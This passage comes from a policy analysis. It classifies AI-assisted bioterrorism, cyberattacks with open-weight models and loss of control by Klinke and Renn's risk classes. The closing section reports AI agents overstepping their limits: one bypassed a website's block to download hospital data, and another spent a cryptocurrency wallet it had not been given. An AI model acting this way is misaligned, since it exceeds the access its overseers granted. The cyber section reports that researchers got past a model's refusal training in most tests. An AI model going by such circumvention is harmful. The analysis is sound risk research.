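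Reporting biased hiring decisions would be difficult to arrange because they are harder to recognise than crashes. A crash damages the car and often injures someone who knows it happened. To recognise a wrongful rejection, someone has to work out who should have got the job, and employers rarely learn how well a rejected applicant would have performed. Regulators could still ask employers for the number of applications and the rejection rate for each group. These figures would be roughly comparable to crashes per mile, and regulators could use them to decide where to investigate.

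Correcting past decisions is even harder. After a driverless-car crash, insurance pays for the damage, and a software update can protect people the car meets later. Updating a benefits model, however, leaves each earlier decision in place until somebody reopens the file. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the government promised most victims at least €30,000 each, but officials were still working through the claims years after the cabinet fell.

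## AI help with biological weapons

The worry is that an AI model could give people who want to start an epidemic the knowledge and practical advice that otherwise take years of training to acquire. A single such epidemic could kill more people than the roughly 1.2 million who die on the world's roads each year. Driverless cars crash often enough for insurers to learn from the record, but there is no comparable record here because no epidemic is known to have been started with an AI model's help.

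### Why Cyclops fits known diseases

In 1999 Klinke and Renn listed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the Cyclops risks, because human behaviour makes their probability uncertain. AI may increase the number of people who could make a biological weapon. But an epidemic of a known disease would do much the same damage wherever the attacker had learned to cause it. The published criteria support roughly these scores:

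| Criterion | Epidemic that someone causes with AI help |
|---|---|
| Extent of damage | Very high: possibly millions of deaths |
| Probability of occurrence | Low in most forecasts |
| Incertitude | Very high for the probability, lower for the worst case |
| Ubiquity | Potentially worldwide |
| Persistency | Years, or longer if the disease becomes established |
| Reversibility | No for deaths, and rarely for an established disease |
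| Delay effect | Short: weeks or months |
| Violation of equity | High: people who never use AI bear the risk too |
| Potential of mobilization | Moderate now, very high after an attack |

The potential damage is enough to place this risk outside the normal area. The Cyclops class requires that assessors can estimate the maximum damage, and past epidemics provide a rough upper limit. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed about 50 million people by common estimates, and the World Health Organization attributes about 15 million deaths to the first two years of COVID-19. Past epidemics don't provide a similar guide to the probability, which depends on how many people want to cause an epidemic, how many of them try and how much a model helps them. The Damocles class would fit only if somebody could show that the probability is low, and so far people have only estimated it.

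The main alternative is Pythia, the class for risks whose probability and damage are both uncertain. If AI helped someone create a virus unlike any in nature, past epidemics would no longer indicate the maximum death toll. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that an epidemic started by a lone attacker with a known virus would kill between 100,000 and 10 million people. The upper estimate rises to 100 million if AI or other tools also help to discover new viruses.

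People disagree about how close AI is to that ability. In work published in *Science* in 2026, researchers used a model trained on genetic sequences to generate viruses that infect bacteria. The blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, denies that these viruses were really new. The post compares the model to one trained on 134 copies of a famous poem, which produces a slightly altered version when given the opening line. The blogger still wants such research to stop. If the blogger is right that the viruses were not really new, Pythia describes a future risk better than the present one.

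Known viruses also partly fit the Pythia class, because Righetti's range for them is already a hundredfold. They fit the Cyclops class only because it depends on the worst case, which is easier to estimate than the damage from a typical attack. On balance, AI help with known diseases looks like a Cyclops risk, and AI help with new ones looks like a Pythia risk.

### Trials of whether AI helps beginners

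For a Cyclops risk, a regulator's first priority is to find out how likely the harm is. Researchers can investigate one part of this question by measuring how much a model helps untrained people in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial, held in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Both groups had eight weeks for tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in how to do the tasks.

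In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three of the trial's core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. Because only nine people succeeded, the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

The AI group did slightly better on other measures. It had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI came to think less of its help as the weeks passed, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

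Novices gain much more from AI when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. The share of correct answers was therefore about 3.4 times as high with AI. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds.

Researchers disagree about why AI seems to help more in on-screen tests than in the laboratory. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by practice, which a chatbot can't easily teach in writing. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that existing tests of models arguably miss the physical obstacles that sceptics consider most important. But Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on inexperience as protection, because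 they think the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic laboratory skills.

A later analysis of the 2025 trial partly supports the second view. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Some failures that looked like poor lab technique had therefore begun with that advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

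That trial has not yet appeared. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection published a small study of whether its new model helps a novice plan the reconstruction of a virus more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, does. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the result is not statistically significant and covers a single pathogen. The comparison is also narrower than the one in the 2025 trial because it measures only what the new model adds to an older one. It could therefore show no difference even if both models were dangerous. Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage.

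All these studies concern novices. An attacker with a biology degree starts closer to success and may be better at spotting bad advice. METR (2026) points out that trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

### What forecasters expect

Trials cannot show how many people want to cause an epidemic, so researchers also ask experts to estimate the overall risk. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 (*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*).

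In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. When asked to assume that AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving, the same experts raised the figure to 1.5%. Most of them expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025.

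The 2025 laboratory trial showed that a model can beat virologists on a written test and still be of little use to a beginner, so it would be wrong to conclude that the risk is 1.5%. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict that trial's outcome. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, with 16%.

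The same forecasters estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether by attack or by accident. Their median was 0.3% before they saw the trial's results. Of the 65 who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, which brought the median down to 0.2%. The median was 0.7% when they considered a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group.

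So a fivefold effect in the laboratory would roughly double the forecast risk. This is plausible because an attacker needs materials, a workable plan and the determination to go through with it, as well as skill. Even very good trials can therefore resolve only part of the uncertainty.

### From a probability to expected deaths

The forecasts varied widely around the median. A quarter of the 77 forecasters put the probability at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The table multiplies these probabilities by three possible death tolls from Righetti's range for known viruses. The middle one is his central figure of 2.5 million.

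| Annual probability | If 100,000 die | If 2.5 million die | If 10 million die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (lower quartile) | 5 a year | 125 a year | 500 a year |
| 0.3% (median) | 300 a year | 7,500 a year | 30,000 a year |
| 1% (upper quartile) | 1,000 a year | 25,000 a year | 100,000 a year |

The expected harm ranges from 5 to 100,000 deaths a year, and half of the forecasters gave probabilities outside this range. The low end would hardly justify a separate regulator, while the high end is more than twice the number of deaths on American roads. These figures also include accidents and attacks that have nothing to do with AI.

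Righetti tries to isolate AI's contribution. He considers only individuals and very small groups, and multiplies the number of people who could make a virus by the share who would try, the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic and the deaths that would follow. Without further help from AI, he estimates a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year and about 2,000 expected deaths. He then supposes that AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus and also helps attackers plan. This raises the probability to 1% and the expected deaths to 14,000, with a range from 1,200 to 305,000.

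Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed his model and arrived at similar medians, though their median for this scenario was somewhat lower, at 8,000 deaths. Their agreement supports his estimates less than independent forecasts would, because they had read his reasoning first. Some of the reviewers' individual ranges did not overlap.

Multiplying probability by damage is a poor way to assess this risk, because an official could pick a respectable forecaster to support almost any policy.

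### Why research cannot settle the frequency

Klinke and Renn's advice to establish the probability suits earthquakes and floods because each decade of records improves the estimate, and publishing it doesn't change the hazard. Attackers, however, respond to what defenders do. GIT Sicherheit's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis* notes that terrorists, unlike hurricanes, can be informed, deceived or deterred.

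Suppose nine out of ten companies that make DNA to order check their customers. An attacker who chose a supplier at random would have a 90% chance of facing a check, but one who looked for the tenth company would face none. Researchers who measured how often checks caught careless buyers would therefore greatly overestimate how well checks protect against careful ones.

The research itself can also change the risk. Righetti assumes that more people will try if they learn that AI makes success much more likely, so he doubles the rate of attempts among science graduates. In his model, a 10% success rate among these graduates by itself leads to fewer than 10,000 expected deaths a year. If one in a million of them also tried each year, the figure would exceed 100,000. Publishing a trial that found a large effect could therefore raise the danger above the trial's own estimate.

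Models also change faster than researchers can test them. According to METR, preparing and running the 2025 trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. AI companies launched four new frontier models during the trial, and the results came out six months after it ended. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year. This would help, particularly as adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap, but companies would still have replaced the tested models by the time each result came out.

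Aven and Renn (2009) gave special attention to terrorism in *The Role of Quantitative Risk Assessments for Characterizing Risk and Uncertainty*. Righetti reports that they favoured "semi-quantitative" analysis, which combines numbers with a description of the threat, and regarded expert judgement as the main way to reduce uncertainty. This approach is sensible when attacks are too rare for statistics. But experts did badly in their forecasts of the 2025 trial, one of the few cases in which anyone has checked expert judgement on this subject.

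The US government has experience with such estimates. *Improving Homeland Security Decisions*, by Abbas, Tambe and von Winterfeldt, describes a 2004 presidential directive that required regular assessments of the biological weapons threat. A National Academies committee reviewed the method behind the 2006 assessment and wanted the government to connect the assessment to managing the risk. That is good advice for AI too, because trials can show that a particular safeguard has become urgent even though they can't establish a stable frequency.

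### Company safeguards and DNA screening

While research continues, a regulator's second priority for a Cyclops risk is to prevent surprises. AI companies have done some of this themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than it had used before, including filters that block dangerous answers about biological weapons. Anthropic had not shown that the model was dangerous but could no longer rule it out. OpenAI activated similar safeguards for its ChatGPT agent in July, without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice do severe harm.

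Both companies acted before anyone knew the probability, and METR's experience suggests they were right to do so. Filters take months to develop, so a company that waited for an alarming trial result would have no tested safeguard ready when it came.

It is harder to judge how well the safeguards work. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of requests about biological weapons. But an attacker can rephrase a refused request, and if each of 50 attempts had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 64% of the time. One answer is far from enough to build a weapon, and a company can close an account long before the fiftieth attempt. Companies therefore need to watch for suspicious users as well as count refusals.

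In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases, found through its monitoring, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company blocked them although no law required it to. The five cases give little indication of how many went undetected, but they provide some evidence about use by scientists, and the published laboratory trials have tested only beginners.

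Screening DNA orders protects against attackers regardless of which AI model they use. The supplier checks whether an order matches a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Many of the largest suppliers do this voluntarily. A 2024 US framework tied screening to federal research funding, and the White House ordered a revision in May 2025. In September 2026, Gounder still found gaps.

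The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected the two measures together to reduce the risk substantially. They put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a particular virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also kept their models proprietary and protected them against users who try to get round the safeguards, and if the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is about 21,000 fewer expected deaths a year. This figure relies on the experts' judgement and on models staying proprietary, which a company can no longer ensure once it has released a model for anyone to download.

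### Liability and insurance

Klinke and Renn also recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance for Cyclops risks. The European Union's revised product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, makes producers of defective software liable without proof of negligence. Victims must still show that the product was defective and caused their injury. After an epidemic, they would have to trace the outbreak to one attacker and then show that the attack would have failed without a chatbot's answers.

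The damage would also far exceed any company's wealth. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti uses, 2.5 million deaths amount to about $22 trillion. A company can't lose more than it owns, so liability for damage beyond that amount gives it no further reason to be careful.

Insurance could cover a small part, but an insurer must be able to set a premium. A hypothetical policy might pay $100 billion if humans caused a large outbreak. The fair premium would be $5 million a year at the forecasters' lower quartile of 0.005% and $1 billion a year at their upper quartile of 1%. Woo (2005), in *A Terrorism Risk Analyst’s Perspective on TRIA*, told the US Congress that insurers become more hesitant to cover terrorism as confidence in the risk estimates falls. Congress had already responded to that problem in 2002 with a law under which the government shares insurers' losses from terrorist attacks.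 A similar law for AI would pay some victims, but taxpayers would bear the largest losses, which would weaken the incentive that Klinke and Renn wanted liability to create.

### Preparing for an epidemic

Emergency management comes last in Klinke and Renn's ranking for Cyclops risks, but there is a good case for moving it up for this risk. Early detection of outbreaks, stocks of protective equipment and factories that can quickly produce a new vaccine all reduce the number of deaths, and none of them depends on knowing how likely an attack is. In an epidemic that would otherwise kill 2.5 million people, measures that prevented a fifth of the deaths would save 500,000 lives, whether the chance of that epidemic had been 0.005% or 1%.

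Attackers can adapt to some of these measures too, for instance by choosing a disease that has no vaccine. But the measures also help against natural epidemics, which will occur even if nobody attacks, so money spent on them is much less likely to be wasted than money spent on estimating an attack frequency that keeps changing.

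## Hacking ability in models anyone can download

AI models can now find flaws in software and write exploits, which are programs that use those flaws to break in. Attackers can use either closed or open-weight models. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can block dangerous requests, watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download, run and alter, and the developer has no control over the copies. The WBGU class of a cyberattack can therefore depend on which kind of model the attacker used.

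### What attackers have done so far

Unlike AI-assisted epidemics, AI-assisted cyberattacks have already happened. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American defence consultancy Booz Allen, lists three cases. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which AI did almost all the work. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test. By mid-August, suspected Chinese operators had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in one Asian country. The first two cases involved closed models, and in the first, Anthropic was able to shut down the spies' accounts.

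Ordinary criminals seem to have changed less. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (September 2026) saw good evidence that attackers use AI to write deceptive emails, copy websites and carry out parts of a break-in, but saw no increase in attacks through flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. He guesses that old flaws still work well enough that criminals have no reason to look for new ones.

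A wave of announcements of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, also mentions a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, though he thinks the industry is robbed too often for this to be a good indicator.

Counting announced flaws is a poor way to measure attacks, because defenders find flaws too. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla had just gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. The fixes made Firefox users safer, even though they would appear as an alarming spike on a graph of known flaws. Nobody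 has published a good estimate of how much damage open-weight models have added.

### One harm, two sets of scores

The published criteria support roughly these scores for a major AI-assisted cyberattack:

| Criterion | With a closed model | With an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of damage | High: billions of dollars, and deaths if hospitals or power fail | Similar for one attack, possibly more in total |
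| Probability of occurrence | Uncertain | Uncertain, but higher |
| Incertitude | High, though the developer can see how customers use the model | Very high, since nobody can see most of the use |
| Ubiquity | Limited to customers the developer accepts | Worldwide |
| Persistency | Days to months for most damage | The same for the damage, indefinite for the ability |
| Reversibility | Yes for most systems, no for stolen data | The same for the damage, no for the release |
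| Delay effect | Short | Short once an attack begins |
| Violation of equity | High: victims need not be customers | High: victims have no say in the release |
| Potential of mobilization | Moderate | Moderate, with a public dispute over releases |

Hacking ability in a closed model looks like a Cyclops risk. Past attacks give a rough idea of the worst case. For example, the White House estimated that NotPetya, a 2017 attack that spread from Ukraine around the world, caused about $10 billion in damage. The probability depends on what people decide to do, as it does with biological weapons. The main alternative, Pythia, would fit better if AI let one group attack thousands of organisations at once, because NotPetya would then be a poor guide to the worst case. A thief who copied a closed model's weights would turn it into something close to an open-weight model.

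Publishing a model's weights spreads its hacking ability to every country, and no one can take it back. This changes two of the answers used to classify the risk. Britain's AI Security Institute writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that releasing a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", which is nearly the same wording as the definition of the Pandora class.

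But a Pandora risk is also supposed to have a merely plausible cause, and a model that writes working exploits can almost certainly help someone break into a computer. On a strict reading, the risk therefore belongs in the Pythia class instead, where the cause is established and the size of the damage is unknown.

On the strict reading, better evidence of harm would move the risk to Pythia, where the remedies are weaker because nobody can enforce limits on place and time of use once strangers have copied the files. Klinke and Renn can't have intended that, since their advice gets stricter when the cause is proven. They want regulators to quickly ban or replace their imaginary chemical when research confirms that it does irreversible or very persistent damage. It is more sensible to treat "merely plausible" as the least evidence that Pandora requires, and to keep well-proven risks in that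 class if they spread everywhere and can't be undone.

### The damage passes and the ability stays

A harder problem is that Klinke and Renn assumed the damage itself would persist, as it does when DDT builds up in birds and fish. With downloadable models, the means of doing more damage persists, but the typical damage can be repaired. After most cyberattacks, the victim restores its systems from backups within weeks, though some harms, such as the theft of medical records, can't be undone.

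This matters because a means of damage differs from a pollutant in two ways. DDT poisons wildlife without anyone deciding that it should, whereas a model does nothing until someone runs it. Defenders can also use a model after its release to make it less dangerous, but a sample of DDT gives no one a similar way to clean up a river. Suppose an open-weight model can find 1,000 serious flaws in the software hospitals use. If its makers run the same model first and fix 900 of those flaws, attackers are left with 100.

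The danger can also grow again, because programmers keep writing software with new flaws and users find ways to get better results from a model months after its release. None of the nine criteria accounts for this rise and fall in the danger.

Assessors could address this by scoring persistency and reversibility twice, once for the damage and once for the spread of whatever causes it. Hacking with an open-weight model would then belong in the Pandora class, because the release is permanent even though most of the damage isn't. Scoring only the damage would put it in the Pythia class, but assessors would then need to explain how to enforce Pythia's limits.

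### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Closed models have so far reached each new level of hacking ability first. Defenders therefore have time to use the closed model to find and fix flaws before an open-weight model catches up.

In July 2026 AISI estimated this lag behind closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them in simulated company networks. Attacking one network required 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and almost seven months earlier in that network. The networks had no human defenders, so these scores don't show how an attack on a well-run bank would go.

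In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). It used an index that combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between a closed model from March (157) and one from April (162), and that the best closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

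In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured general ability rather than hacking. For each open-weight model, he looked up the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

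The difference between 64 and 93 days matters because a gap measured today grows by a day every day until the next open release, while defenders' head start ended when the weights came out. Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months is a gap that grows this way. On its scores, closed models passed GLM-5.3's level in April, and Z.ai planned to publish the weights at the end of August, so defenders had about five months at most.

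The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model on material that resembles a public test, so a public score may overstate the model's ability. However, AISI still found a lag of only four to seven months using its own tests. In its latest results, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a model whose weights came out in November performed about as well as a closed model from June. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed broadly the same while the models anyone can download have become more capable.

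### Whether the lag is long enough to patch

Suppose a company gets access to a new closed model on day 0 and uses it to find a serious flaw in a program that runs on 10,000 hospital computers. The company needs 60 days to write and test a fix. After that, hospitals install the fix on half of the remaining computers every 30 days. The number still exposed when an open-weight model can find the same flaw depends on the lag:

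| Lag | Time left once the fix is ready | Computers still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 195 days (middle of Epoch AI's estimate) | 135 days | About 440 |
| 120 days (bottom of AISI's range) | 60 days | 2,500 |
| 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro's general lag at release) | 4 days | About 9,100 |

In this example, a six-month lag is fairly comfortable, but a two-month lag is nearly useless. Even the first row is too optimistic, because it rests on the assumption that attackers have to find the flaw themselves, when a published fix shows them where to look.

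In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) and their colleagues at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could use published fixes to build attacks on Firefox. Mozilla often publishes the code of a fix days before users receive it. Given only what was public when each version came out, the model produced a working attack on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The fastest took 12 hours, and the researchers allowed no more than 48. Firefox ships an update every week, so if a fix becomes public just after an update and an attack takes two days to build, users could be exposed for the remaining five days.

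The experiment has limits. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on preparation and earlier tests. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser cost about the same in total and failed. An attacker would still have to lure people to a malicious website.

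In the hospital example, though, publishing the fix on day 60 would end the head start. Two days later an attacker could have an exploit, and about 9,500 of the 10,000 computers would still be exposed under either estimate of the lag. Keeping source code private helps only partly. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview could build working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and also from 8 of 21 fixes for Windows, whose code Microsoft doesn't publish. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then to ship them faster. Faster updates would protect users whether attackers use closed or open-weight models.

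### Substitutes, and the switch to new cryptography

Klinke and Renn's first priority for a Pandora risk is to develop substitutes. A hosted model can replace an open-weight one for many customers, although it can't offer the same privacy or control. Developers could also publish models without special training in hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai instead trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

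Defenders can also replace the target, an option chemical regulators lack. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps passwords, payments and messages secret by relying on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so no software update can repair the old methods. The remedy is to switch to newer "post-quantum" standards, which the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers. According to the companies, those standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses.

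The statement names no algorithms. The companies are keeping their methods secret and see no immediate threat to the public. American agencies sounded less certain in their own notices on 2 December. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three agencies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate notice from the National Security Agency described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The two notices may be compatible if the danger is mainly to information that must stay secret for years.

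Both companies now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, though they had previously expected it to take several more years. The end of June is almost seven months after the statement, so if open-weight models reach this ability six to seven months after closed ones, the companies would finish at about the time an outsider could repeat the discovery. They probably have less time than that, because they made the discoveries "in recent months" and won't give the dates. It is also unclear whether a lag measured on released models and hacking tests applies to unreleased models doing mathematics. Most banks, hospitals and small firms will take longer to switch than the two AI companies.

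Switching can't protect encrypted messages that someone has already recorded. They can keep the messages and read them once a method of attack becomes available, so this damage would be irreversible. The substitutes also carry risk, because NIST issued the first post-quantum standards only in 2024 and researchers have had far less time to attack them than the methods they replace. Even so, this substitution is better than most that Klinke and Renn had in mind, because it will protect users no matter who has which model.

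### Containment before release

The second priority for a Pandora risk is to reduce and contain the source. No one can contain a model after its weights are public, so this advice applies only before release. Anthropic took a similar approach in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

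Z.ai also used staged access, but only for two weeks, when it gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners and held back the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with Anthropic and OpenAI, which permanently require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of writing exploits. Two weeks is enough to test a model and warn a few companies, but the hypothetical hospital supplier needed 60 days to write one fix.

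Z.ai also added safeguards, such as training the model to reject malicious tasks. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor that sells closed models, but other evidence also suggests that such safeguards are weak. Ament and colleagues triggered no refusals when they attacked Firefox, though they had described the task as a security exercise. AISI adds that people with access to the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse.

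The law does little to contain open weights. The EU AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk. Signatories to the Code of Practice agree to examine the risk of large-scale cyberattacks, but neither the Code nor California's SB 53 forbids publishing weights. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. That power is effective for a closed model, but if the provider of an open-weight model deleted its own copy, thousands of others would remain, many of them outside the EU.

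Emergency management should rank higher for this risk, as it should for epidemics, than it does in Klinke and Renn, who put it last. A hospital that has tested its backups and can work on paper for a week can recover from an attack, whichever model the attacker used.

### The case for openness

Many people think containment would do more harm than good. Open-weight models let a hospital analyse records without sending them to another company, and no provider can change or withdraw a model that the hospital depends on. Researchers need access to weights for some safety work. The models are also cheap. In AISI's tests, an attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with a leading closed model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, which got less far. Low prices also help attackers, but defenders may benefit more because they have more computers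 to check.

In Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, also says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. The journalists Baptista and Chen report a narrower version of this argument from Z.ai, that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, which would otherwise stay with a few companies. The complaint is reasonable given Project Glasswing, because a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may not be among the defenders Anthropic trusts.

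Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made the most influential defence of open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that critics should measure marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. They also argued that critics should account for existing defences and for new ones that the model makes possible. At the time, they found too little evidence that open models added much cybersecurity risk.

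The evidence has changed since 2024, but the question is still the right one. Lambert asked it in autumn 2026, when GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month. He saw little public evidence that much had changed, and concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Claude Mythos Preview had been released in April. After Black October he largely stood by this but admitted he was nervous. He now thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period in which the whole software industry has to change how it works.

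Saxe replies in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most cybercrime isn't held back by any single task, such as finding a flaw. He thinks AI agents that criminals run privately could help with many tasks at once. If he is right, counting new flaws will miss much of the added harm, and no provider will be there to notice it.

The marginal-risk test also depends on the baseline chosen. Suppose each new open-weight model makes successful attacks 10% more common than the last. Every release passes the test when compared with its predecessor, yet after ten releases successful attacks are about 2.6 times as common. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of about 2021 in OpenAI's comparison, avoids this problem but makes each later release appear responsible for harm that earlier ones had already made possible.

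In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Later that month, Uren (2026) argued that open-weight models had already made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. He is right that withholding a model achieves little once anyone can download an equally capable one. But his argument doesn't extend to the next, more capable model, because its developer can still choose how long only defenders have access to it.

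## Loss of human control over AI systems

An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, for instance by searching websites and running programs. In 2026, agents repeatedly went beyond what anyone had asked of them, but their developers could still retrain them or switch them off. Most people who fear a loss of control are worried about a worse case, which the International AI Safety Report describes as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

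The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates "decisive" catastrophes, which come abruptly, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. A gradual loss of influence belongs with the slow harms, so the severe case here is the decisive one. The published criteria support roughly these scores:

| Criterion | Agent that exceeds its instructions | Lasting loss of control |
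|---|---|---|
| Extent of damage | Small so far: copied files, a break-in, some stolen money | No agreed upper limit |
| Probability of occurrence | Close to one each year | Disputed: from about 0.1% to 20% or more this century |
| Incertitude | High, since developers discover many cases late | Very high |
| Ubiquity | Any computer connected to the internet | Worldwide |
| Persistency | Days to months | Permanent |
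| Reversibility | Mostly yes | No |
| Delay effect | None, though discovery takes months | Unknown |
| Violation of equity | High: outsiders bear the damage | High: people who never use AI bear it too |
| Potential of mobilization | Moderate and growing | High |

### What agents did in 2026

OpenAI published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October its disclosure page listed 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, and the company often learned of them months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

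In one case, after a government website refused its request, an internal model bypassed the block and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The question of whether this was ethical had appeared several times in its written reasoning. On 26 June, another model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. It reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned" and made a payment. OpenAI discovered this in September.

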